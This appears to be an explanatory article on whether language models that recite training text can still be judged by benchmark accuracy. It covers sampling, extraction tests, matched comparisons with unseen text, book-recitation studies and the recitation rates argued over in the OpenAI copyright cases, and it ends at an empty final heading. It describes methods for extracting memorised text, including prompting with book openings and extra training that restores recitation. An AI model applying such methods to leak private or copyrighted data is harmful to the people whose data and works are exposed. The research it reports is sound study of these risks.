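# Whether a language model that can recite its training data can be judged by the accuracy of its new answers

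## How a model can recite its training text, and the dispute over what that shows

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train these models on an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web, called training data. Models can reproduce some of it word for word. The Atlantic's *AI’s Memorization Crisis* (2026) reported that when researchers at Stanford and Yale tested four commercial models on thirteen books, Claude reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel. The same models also answer exam questions in medicine, law and mathematics, often correctly. People disagree about whether the ability to recite training data casts doubt on these answers, since a model that can recite a novel may be reciting its answers too.

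### How a model writes

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. A token is usually a word or part of a word. In The Atlantic's illustration, "hello, my friend" becomes *he*, *llo*, *my*, *fri* and *end*. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

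Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives an example of predicting the next word after "So long and thanks for" from a four-word vocabulary. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The program then has to pick a token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely one, here "all". The same prompt then gives the same output every time, and the prose tends to be generic and repetitive. Most systems therefore sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, so that "all" comes up 44% of the time and "that" 8%. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model uses the extended text to compute probabilities for the next position. Engineers can also adjust how random the draw is by dividing the scores by a number, called the temperature,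 before applying softmax. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. A temperature of 10 gives each of the four words a probability of roughly a quarter.

A model answers a question by the same process, with no separate part of the program for answers. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:" to signal that an answer comes next. If the model gives "Charles" a high probability, and then gives "Darwin" a high probability after "Charles", it has answered the question.

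The scores come from the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it that training sets. A large model has many billions of them. During training, a computer runs the model over a stretch of real text and records the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next at each position. The penalty at that position is −log *p*, so a probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of 0.82, and a probability of 0.99 gives a penalty of only 0.01. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and the computer repeats the process on more text. Dolma, one open collection of English training text, holds three trillion tokens. Two shorter stages usually follow, and both change the weights again. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and then on pairs of responses of which people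 preferred one.

The penalty falls in the same way whether the weights come to capture a rule of grammar, the fact that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*, or a line of Shakespeare word for word, because all three help to predict text. Once training is over, the model can no longer consult the training data. Unless someone connects it to a search engine or pastes in a document, it has only the prompt and its weights to write from, so whatever it recites must be in the weights in some form.

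### One line, recited or not

The first Harry Potter novel opens with a sentence about Mr. and Mrs. Dursley that ends "perfectly normal, thank you very much". Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab say that most models with around seven billion weights, which is small by current standards, supply the last four words when given the sentence through "normal". This is verbatim recall, in which the output repeats a training passage that the prompt did not contain.

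A model recites a famous sentence by the same process it uses to produce any other text. The sentence occurs many times in text from the web, and each occurrence nudges the weights towards giving "thank" a high probability at that point, then "you", and so on. Suppose each of the four words is one token with a probability of 0.99. The whole phrase then has a probability of 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, will produce it every time, and sampling will produce it about 96 times in a hundred. In a court filing reprinted in HackerNoon's *Because it cannot sue ChatGPT for mimicry*, OpenAI's lawyers compared the effect of repetition to an American who hears "I pledge allegiance" and completes the line by reflex.

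A different opening, "The couple next door were proud to say that they were", could continue with "vegetarian", "expecting", "the", "finally" or dozens of other words. Suppose the most likely word has a probability of 0.44, as in the textbook example, and the same holds at every later step. Then even the most likely run of fifty tokens has a probability of about 1.5 in a billion billion. Two samples will almost certainly differ, and a continuation of that length will very probably match nothing in the training data. By contrast, at a probability of 0.99 per token, the model would reproduce fifty tokens of the recited line without error about 60% of the time.

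Even in a wholly new sentence, some words are almost forced by the ones before them, and a recited passage may have places where the model could easily have chosen a different word. At those places, sampling will sometimes depart from a memorised passage that greedy decoding would have followed to the end, which is why The Atlantic describes sampling as a way of "concealing copies of training text" as well as a source of variety. Greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, which can look like recitation even when the answer does not come from the training data.

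The Stanford researchers also traced which parts of the Dursley prompt each word of the output depended on. "Thank" depended on the name "Dursley", while "much" depended only on the "thank" and "very" just before it, as it might in any English sentence. Prompts about "Mr and Mrs Slytherin, of number twenty-one" produced the same ending. So the recited line came partly from something specific to the novel and partly from general patterns of English, and the researchers describe recitation as "intertwined" with the model's general ability.

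### The two arguments

One side argues that a model's weights store text, because the model can recite long passages. The same weights produce its answers by the same process, so on this view a right answer is stored text retrieved in response to the question. A high score would then measure how much text the model has stored, not its ability.

The other side argues that the passages a model can recite are a tiny part of everything it can output, and that most of what it writes matches no training text. On this view, an examiner can mark this new text right or wrong, and the marks count as evidence just as they would for a person's answers.

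In the best-known recent exchange, Alex Reisner wrote in The Atlantic that AI "stores information and accesses it". The legal scholar Matthew Sag replies in *The Fallacy of Compression* that one memorised work does not prove that everything is memorised, a point he draws from a longer law article. Both are mainly concerned with copyright.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, gave the clearest early statement of the first view, as it applies to right answers, in a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM. He called what models do "universal approximate retrieval" and compared them to job candidates asked why manhole covers are round. When an interviewer first asked that question, the answer may have revealed something about the candidate's reasoning, but now it mostly reveals who has studied lists of interview questions. This is a looser claim than word-for-word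 storage, since approximate retrieval can combine pieces of many texts. It is also compatible with models succeeding. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati placed current reasoning models somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching, and still said "We are in wondrous times" about an OpenAI model's solution of a well-known open problem in mathematics. In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI took the opposite attitude, saying it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to discount it because of how they do it.

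The dispute predates language models. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that answers every conceivable question by looking up a reply prepared in advance. As Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the machine gives human-like responses without intelligence. If Blockhead is possible even in principle, good answers alone do not show how a system arrived at them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, finds a similar split in the present debate. Some hold that success at a task that seems to need thought is enough to establish a capacity for thought, while others hold that no amount of success would be enough, because of the way models achieve it. Most practitioners fall somewhere in between. Schwarzschild (2024), in *Rethinking LLM memorization*, reports that most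 of them believe, at least informally, that models both memorise some of their training data and learn from it in ways that carry over to new settings.

### What a score is evidence of

Both arguments are about accuracy, which can mean two things. A model that gets 655 out of 1,000 questions right has an accuracy of 65.5% on those questions, however it found the answers. But people mostly want to know how well the model will answer new questions. NIST's *New Report*, which the US standards agency published in February 2026, calls performance on a test's fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". In this dispute, judging a model by its accuracy means treating its benchmark accuracy as evidence of its generalized accuracy.

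Statisticians have a well-understood way of making that step. Evan Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The score then estimates the model's average over that population, with a margin of error that shrinks as the test gets longer. One of the paper's invented models scores 65.5% on 5,000 mathematics questions. The standard error is the square root of 0.655 × 0.345 / 5,000, or about 0.7 percentage points, so the model's population average probably lies within 1.3 points of its score. With 100 questions, the standard error would be almost 5 points.

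The calculation depends on assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three that are together sufficient:

1. The test data are independent of the model, which implies, for example, that developers did not train on them.
2. The test items are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
3. There are enough items for the average to be a reasonable approximation.

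They add that the inference is sometimes valid even if the model and the test are not fully independent, though the margin of error may be much wider.

Recitation can undermine the first of these. A margin of 1.3 points does not help if the 5,000 questions and their answers were in the training data, because the model's success on them might then come from a source that is unavailable for the next question, as in the manhole-cover problem. According to the first argument, the independence condition always fails, because every right answer comes from the training data in the relevant sense. According to the second, the condition holds for nearly everything a model writes, so an examiner only needs to avoid the exceptions.

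The "next questions" are questions of the same kind. Using a good score in school mathematics to predict the quality of legal advice is a separate inference, which Freiesleben and Zezulka treat as having its own assumptions. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that benchmark scores are a poor guide to competence across a range of tasks, which could be true even if no model had ever recited its training text. Accuracy in this sense also doesn't settle whether a model understands anything. But the reason behind a right answer matters to anyone who wants to rely on the next one. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says in the Quanta article that people want models to be right for the right reason because they could then trust them.

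### Copyright and privacy

Much of the evidence about recitation comes from work on other questions. Nicholas Carlini, who helped lead the first studies to get large models to output their training data, explains in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025) that the studies aimed to find leaks of personal information such as phone numbers and medical records. The researchers therefore chose prompts to bring out the worst case. They reported a minimum amount of memorisation and did not estimate the average. On copyright, Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented AI companies, told The Atlantic he was unsure whether a model "contains" a copy of a book or holds instructions for making one on request. The answer could decide whether a court orders a company to destroy a model.

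In privacy and copyright, a single case can matter even if the model rarely recites its training data. One patient's leaked record is a breach of privacy, and one recited novel can support a lawsuit. The novel has no effect on a mathematics score, though, because no question requires the model to recite it. A remembered answer of two or three words can raise that score, but a privacy researcher or a copyright lawyer would have little reason to look for it.

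## What counts as memorised text

In everyday speech, people can memorise a fact, such as the capital of France, as well as a poem. Researchers who study recitation use the word more narrowly. In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann follow common technical usage and reserve the term for exact or near-exact copies of a substantial portion of a training text. They accept that a model might memorise isolated facts or a writer's style, but their definition doesn't cover these. It also excludes a two-word exam answer, even if the model learned it from an answer key.

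### Memorised, extracted and regurgitated text

Cooper and Grimmelmann, whose definition Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) quotes in full, count a specific piece of training data as memorised if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. Any method of reconstruction counts, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish memorisation from extraction and regurgitation. Extraction means deliberately getting a model to output a memorised passage, for example by typing the first half of a news article to obtain the second half. Regurgitation means the model outputs a memorised passage whether or not the user wanted it, as when someone asks for an original story and gets a page of a published novel. Every extraction is therefore also a regurgitation, and either one implies that the model had memorised the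 passage, but a model can also memorise a passage that no prompt has ever brought out. In its lawsuit over ChatGPT, The New York Times alleges regurgitation. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that the complaint leaves open whether anyone wrote the prompts in order to get copies, which would make it extraction as well.

The copy must also be of a specific piece of training data. An image generator can draw a recognisable film character without copying any one training picture, and Cooper and Grimmelmann do not count that as memorisation.

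Memorised text is stored in a model's weights, and extraction and regurgitation are events in which it appears in the output. Researchers cannot read a passage directly off the weights, so they infer what a model has memorised from its output or from the probabilities it computes. In practice, they count a passage as memorised when the model gives it a much higher probability than it gives to comparable text outside its training data, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which text is comparable.

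### The 50-token test

The standard test uses a passage from the training data, usually 100 tokens long. The researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens and lets it write 50 more by greedy decoding. If all 50 match the original, the passage counts as extracted. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, as the shortest match that researchers generally accept. A match of that length is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The last four words of the Dursley sentence are far too short to count by this standard.

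Greedy decoding can also miss a passage that the model knows well. A more sensitive version of the test computes the probability of the whole continuation. For a prompt *p* and a continuation of *n* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each computed from everything before it:

P(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ | *p*) = P(*y*₁ | *p*) × P(*y*₂ | *p*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *p*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)

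If the four tokens in a continuation have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.45 and 0.99, the product is about 0.32, so sampling would produce the original wording about one time in three. But if another token has a probability of 0.5 at the third position, greedy decoding will always choose it, and the standard test will record a failure.

To calculate the probability that a model will reproduce the rest of a passage from its opening, researchers feed it the opening and the true continuation together and multiply the probabilities it gives to each token of the continuation. They can do this without sampling any output. They count the passage as extracted if the product exceeds some minimum, often 0.001.

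Whether a text counts as memorised can depend on the test, as a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* shows. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*, gave Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, the opening "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy". The model's greedy continuation matched the book except that it ended in an ellipsis where Fitzgerald has a full stop, so it fails the standard test. Yet the model gave the exact wording a probability of 0.1431, or about one in seven, just below the 0.1477 it gave the version with the ellipsis.

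A near-verbatim test accepts both versions. It allows a small number of edits, typically up to five tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, and adds up the probabilities of all the continuations within that distance. Including one further variant brings the probability for the Gatsby passage to at least 0.358. Adding up every variant is impractical, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than a trillion ways to replace one or two tokens out of 50. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the source of the Gatsby example, describes a shortcut. A program keeps only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the final ones that are close enough to the original. The total can be too low but never too high. For OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, the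 share of Wikipedia passages that counted as extracted rose from 1.42% with exact matching to 2.57% with near-verbatim matching.

### Producing a passage without remembering it

All of these tests check whether a model can produce text from its training data, but a model can also do this without having memorised the text. The simplest case is a prompt that contains the passage and an instruction to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, tried this on the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B, using 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 3,000 from entries written after its training cutoff. The model repeated 70.1% of the seen passages exactly and 70.6% of the unseen ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Without the unseen passages for comparison, a researcher could have wrongly concluded that the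 model had memorised 70% of Wikipedia.

The same problem can arise in published methods. Schwarzschild's *Rethinking LLM memorization* proposed using a computer search to find a prompt, usually gibberish, that makes a model output a given passage. If the prompt is shorter than the passage, the passage counts as memorised. Using a slightly looser criterion for success, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that got Llama 2 13B to produce a 17-token saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training. That prompt contained several words of Brunson's remark. One case does not give the method's error rate, and the model may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but success on this test cannot establish that it did.

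Short matches bring a similar risk. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after extra training on other books. Its prompts were detailed plot summaries, and it counted every match of five words or more. Cooper objects that a model could easily write "two cups on the table" without having read the book, or piece together a phrase about Frodo and Sam from words in the summary. The paper's method removes five-word runs that appear in the prompt, but not phrases the model reassembles from scattered words. Running the same procedure on books published after the models' training would have shown how many matches arise by chance or from the summaries. The paper also reports some unbroken matches of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction.

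Retraining a model without a passage is a more direct way to test whether it needs to have seen the passage to complete it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, did this with models of up to 2.8 billion weights. Their main model had 1.6 billion weights and was trained on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model the first 25, and kept the 151,598 passages for which greedy decoding produced the other 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

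The 40% covers only passages that the first model could already complete. The researchers searched the training data for a sample of the surviving passages and found near-copies of every one. One survivor was a version of the Declaration of Independence that reads "all men (and women) are created equal", and deleting that exact wording leaves the ordinary versions in the data. Others followed a pattern that is predictable from the opening, such as a list of months or a table of bulk discounts. The researchers then filtered much more strictly, deleting any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The share fell to about 1%, and what remained was mostly patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no example of what they call "creative generalization", in which a model would produce a distinctive passage without a near-copy in its training data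 or an obvious pattern to follow.

Cooper and colleagues argue that this experiment does not discredit extraction as evidence of memory, because a model that has seen a near-copy of a passage has, for practical purposes, seen the passage. This seems right for the famous quotations but not for the patterns, since a model that continues a list of months correctly has not necessarily memorised that list. The two groups' views are closer than their papers' titles suggest. A draft reproduced in Liu's slides for a 2025 conference talk, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, calls completion "strong evidence" that a text was in the training data.

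Liu and colleagues also made up to 2,000 damaged copies of a recent text and briefly trained existing models on them. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens in each copy with random ones, choosing different positions each time. Even a model with half a billion weights could then write out the original intact. So a model can store a passage that never appears word for word in its training data, and searching that data for exact copies cannot settle whether a text was new to the model.

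### The matched comparison

Cooper and colleagues address this problem by running every test twice, once on text from the training data and once on similar text that the model cannot have seen, which they call a matched comparison. For OLMo 2 32B, they drew 5,000 passages at random from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the model's training cutoff in December 2023. As controls, they drew 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue by greedy decoding.

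| Length of continuation | Seen passages reproduced | Unseen passages reproduced | Unseen rate as a share of seen rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% | 89% |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

If the experiment had tested only seen text, the whole 7.54% at 10 tokens would have been attributed to memory. But the model also reproduced 1.84% of the continuations it had never seen, so about 24% of the apparent cases would be expected from ordinary prediction, though the comparison cannot show which ones. The problem nearly disappears at 50 tokens, where the rate on unseen text is 0.04%. That figure comes from a single control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

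A model can correctly continue familiar-looking text by generalising, which means applying what it learned from other text. This matters for test scores because many exam answers are shorter than ten tokens. If a model's short answer also appears in its training data, the match is equally weak evidence that the model recited the answer or worked it out, since the two can look identical at that length.

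Greedy decoding gives only a match or a failure. With probabilities, the researchers can choose in advance how often they are willing to be wrong:

1. They choose a false-positive rate, the share of unseen passages that they will accept labelling as memorised by mistake. Their usual choice is 0.1%.
2. They compute the probability of the true continuation for each of the 5,000 controls and sort the results from highest to lowest.
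3. They multiply 0.001 by 5,001 and round down, which gives 5. The fifth-highest control probability becomes the threshold.
4. They compute the same probability for each passage from the training data and call the passage memorised only if it exceeds the threshold.

If the model had never seen a passage under test, the probability it assigns to that passage would come from the same pool as the controls, and would be equally likely to land in any of the 5,001 places in the ranking. It would have a 5 in 5,001 chance, or just under 0.1%, of landing in the top five. Other causes of high probability make no difference, as long as they affect both groups alike. For instance, if each prompt contains the passage being scored, the controls score as high as the passages under test, the threshold rises with them, and the test yields no evidence of memory.

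For 10-token continuations, the threshold was a probability of 0.95 for the whole phrase. For 50 tokens it was 0.0000089, an average probability of about 0.79 per token. The researchers subtracted the 0.1% that would pass by chance. By this count the model had memorised 2.64% of the 50-token continuations but only 1.06% of the 10-token ones, although the shorter test had produced ten times as many raw matches.

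The result depends on the quality of the controls. A new Wikipedia entry can copy old text, and a careful search found 12 controls that did. These pushed the threshold up, so some memorised passages were missed. At the strictest possible setting, removing these controls raised the memorised share from 0.44% to 3.06%. If the controls are instead harder to predict than the passages under test, the threshold is too low and too many passages are counted as memorised. This error is more worrying for anyone who wants to avoid false claims. Sometimes no good controls exist. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so a researcher would have to compare the old ones with other recent mysteries and disclose the substitution.

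### Memorised text that will not come out

Cooper and colleagues also applied the comparison to whole books, using Llama 3.1 70B, a larger Meta model. They paired four books from its training data with later books by the same authors, published after its cutoff. For each pair, they computed the probability of every overlapping 50-token stretch in both books, given the 50 tokens before it. After removing quotations from older works, such as the lines of Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, they set the threshold at the highest probability of any stretch in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten. This method gives no false-positive rate, because overlapping stretches of a single book are not independent random samples.

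| Book in the training data | Later book by the same author | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ |

A probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens is an average of about 0.38 per token, so these numbers are not as low as they look. No stretch of Dan Brown's own prose in his unseen novel had a higher probability than that. A stretch of *The Da Vinci Code* with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is a hundred thousand times more probable than this limit, which is good evidence that the model has memorised it. Text can also be in the training data without leaving a detectable copy in the model. The thriller *Killer Instinct* was in the training data too, but its probabilities were about the same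 as those of the control, and only one stretch exceeded the threshold.

The test for memorisation is how much more probable a passage is than similar unseen text. This answers the objection, which some people raise against extraction, that a program picking tokens at random will eventually produce any text. A model may never output most of what it has memorised. If a passage has probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Judged by the comparison with unseen text, the model has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it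 clears the threshold and someone could obtain it with a realistic number of attempts.

A model may have stored a passage even if a test fails to extract it. The prompt may be the wrong one, or the passage may be too improbable to appear in any feasible number of samples. Commercial chatbots are harder still to test. According to Cooper, models with chatbot training tend not to recite under the standard test, though more training on other text can make them recite memorised passages again. So if someone gives a chatbot the first half of each question in an exam and never gets the second half back, the exam may still have been in its training data.

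## How often models repeat their training text

In January 2024 OpenAI called its models' recitation of news articles "a rare bug". Whether recitation is rare depends on the measure. Researchers can measure how much of the training data a model is able to recite, or how much of the model's output is recited from the training data. The first share can be large while the second is tiny, because users seldom ask for most of what a model has memorised. Published figures range from about one conversation in a million to nearly all of a novel.

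### Share of the training data

The earliest figure for a large model is extremely small. Carlini and others queried GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, and identified by hand 600 passages that it had memorised. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a lower bound of 0.00000015% of the training data, and calls the bound loose. If each passage was only 100 characters long, the 600 would make up 0.00015% of the data, a thousand times as much. The search also missed any memorised passage that the model did not write during the test or that the researchers did not recognise.

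The researchers in the 2023 study had access to the training data. They tested GPT-J, a model with six billion weights that was trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages and code. They drew about 50,000 passages from the Pile at random and ran the standard test on the last 50 tokens of each, using everything before them as the prompt. They concluded that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

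That is more than six million times the GPT-2 figure, though GPT-J is only about four times the size of the largest GPT-2. Most of the increase comes from the method, since a model recites far more when given the true opening of each passage. One per cent of the Pile is about eight gigabytes, as long as some 30,000 copies of *The Great Gatsby*, although part of it is the same text repeated many times.

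### Share of a particular book

An average over a collection can hide large differences within it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B could recite about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several companies used for training. Yet the same model had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

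The researchers used 200 of these books to test 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They chose 100 of the books at random. The other 100 included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, so the sample can't be used to estimate the proportion of heavily memorised books in Books3 as a whole.

For each book, they took the first 100 tokens and computed the probability of the last 50 given the first 50. They repeated this every ten characters of text to the end of the book, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A character of text counts as covered if it lies in at least one 50-token continuation whose probability reaches a chosen minimum, and the book's score is the share of its characters that are covered.

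With the minimum at 0.1%, most books scored below 2% on both Llama 3.1 70B and the older Llama 1 65B, though many scored above 10%. Llama 3.1 70B covered 90.89% of the first Harry Potter novel at a minimum of 1%, and 43.26% at a minimum of 50%, where it would reproduce each covered stretch at least half the time on average. *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta, scored no higher than 0.4% on any model. Coverage of the same book also varied widely between models. At the 1% minimum, Llama 1 65B covered 25.48% of the Harry Potter novel, and Pythia 12B, a smaller model also trained on Books3, covered 0.40%.

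A model with high coverage may still be unable to recite a book from start to finish, because the test gives it 50 new tokens of the real text each time. Cooper and colleagues checked this separately for the Harry Potter novel and got Llama 3.1 70B to produce a near-perfect copy of the whole book from its first few words.

They also checked that the scores measure memory. On *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after the Llama models' training, only the copyright notice and popular quotations counted, and no other stretch reached a probability of one in a quadrillion. Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole books in copyright, could recite only four small parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. All four were widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. So a book can score slightly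 above zero on a model that wasn't trained on it, but only where it quotes something famous.

Results varied similarly in the Stanford and Yale experiments on four commercial models. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered between 4.0% and 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel, depending on the model, and 10% or less in most experiments on eleven books in copyright.

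### Share of ordinary output

In all of these experiments, researchers were trying to make a model recite. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) examines what chatbots write when nobody is trying to make them recite. The researchers gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 everyday prompts, such as a request for a travel blog post about Rwanda or a tutorial on setting up a web server.

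The companies do not disclose their training data, so the researchers searched ten terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. They counted the characters of output in passages of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word in that collection, excluding wording the model had copied from the prompt. These characters made up 7% to 15% of the output on average, depending on the model. The researchers found similar rates in about 73,000 real conversations with older chatbots. The true overlap with the training data could be higher, because the models may also have learned from newer or private text.

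However, a 50-character match is weak evidence that a model has memorized the text. Llama 3.1 8B wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which is exactly 50 characters long, but anyone might write that. Other matches are harder to explain as chance. A fragment from GPT-4o containing the words "frequency of the microwaves matches" appears on only a handful of web pages. The 7–15% figure includes both kinds of match.

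Longer matches are much rarer. About 2.5% of outputs contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. For six of nine models, the longest match contained computer code. Some of these matches occur because programmers often write routine code the same way, but several include variable names and comments that are unlikely to match by chance.

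To see how much overlap is normal, Aerni and colleagues ran the same search on human writing posted online after the models' training cutoffs. They compared Reddit stories and explanations and IMDb film reviews with chatbot output on the same tasks. The median human text had no 50-character matches, while the median overlap for the models was as high as 7.5%. For film reviews, the human median was also zero, but the average was above 7% because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of the 135 reviews that overlapped with existing text by 80% or more, 101 were copies of older IMDb reviews and 21 came from other websites. Apart from the plagiarists, people repeated existing wording less than these chatbots did.

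The task also makes a large difference. Factual writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing. Encyclopedia articles averaged over 27% overlap, while half of the short stories that the models wrote from Reddit prompts had no match. Some of the overlap must come from the stock phrasing of factual prose. To separate phrasing from memory, the researchers tried asking for news articles about events before and after each model's training cutoff. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so about half of the overlap for those events would have been there even if the model had never read about them, though that half could include wording recited from older articles.

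Telling a model not to copy reduces copying on average. Such an instruction cut the overlap for the Llama 3.1 models from around 16% to around 6%, but some outputs across the models tested still contained copied strings of 600 to 700 characters.

### Share of conversations

The largest count of recitation in real use comes from the copyright litigation over ChatGPT. In its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September, OpenAI asks a federal court in Manhattan to decide the news publishers' claims without a trial. The company reports that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim recitation, a rate of 0.00012%.

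By OpenAI's account, the publishers' own experts arrived at similar or lower rates:

- 0.00011% for The New York Times and the Daily News group
- 0.00002% for Ziff Davis
- 0.000008% for the Center for Investigative Reporting
- 0.000002% for The Intercept

The Intercept figure would amount to less than half a conversation out of 20 million, so it must be based on a different denominator. The longest matches OpenAI reports were 43 and 29 words. In a parallel brief against book authors, OpenAI (2026) says that at most 0.00007% of conversations contained text recited from the authors' books, typically a few dozen words at a time.

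These rates cover only the plaintiffs' works. The expert in the news case did not look for anything else ChatGPT might have recited, such as Wikipedia articles, song lyrics or software. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the publishers list more than 10.8 million works, of which their experts say 6.3 million were used in training. OpenAI drew its training data from a much larger pool, including an index of billions of web pages.

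The rates also depend on how people used ChatGPT and how OpenAI had set it up. The conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024, according to *OpenAI's Discovery Dispute* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Anderson Kill. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for copies of old articles and runs a filter meant to block recited text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported in March that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had ordered the company to hand over 88 million more logs from before the filter existed.

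Models recited more of their training text when experts deliberately tried to make them do so. OpenAI's expert, who did not try to force recitation, sent prompts on 710 randomly chosen articles and found none in over 68,000 outputs. Experts for three of the publishing groups did try to force it, using more than 250 million prompts and some models that the public cannot use. By OpenAI's account, they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works, and on average under 4.4% of the text of each work in that group.

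The publishers argue that the 20 million conversations are not a fair sample. In a July 2026 motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026), they accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations or compressing them so that nobody could search them. They also say it replaced millions of the logs they had requested and redacted the sample so heavily that it became unusable. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose, and to find that complete logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" recitation.

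Deleting logs at random would not bias the rate, since the remaining logs would still be representative. But the reported rate would be too low if the missing logs contained more recitation than the rest, as they might if many of them predate the filter, or if the redactions removed recited text. The publishers' experts also found low rates, but those don't settle the question if they searched the same sample. Even so, the true rate would have to be more than 8,000 times the reported one for recitation of these articles to reach 1% of conversations.

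The court had not ruled on these questions by mid-November 2026, and no decision on the July motion had appeared. Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions in March. OpenAI repeated its figure of 24 in 20 million in a brief of 23 October (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). On 11 November, Hendrix wrote in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) that Judge Sidney Stein would "soon take up" whether training on copyrighted text is lawful.

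### Why the figures do not contradict one another

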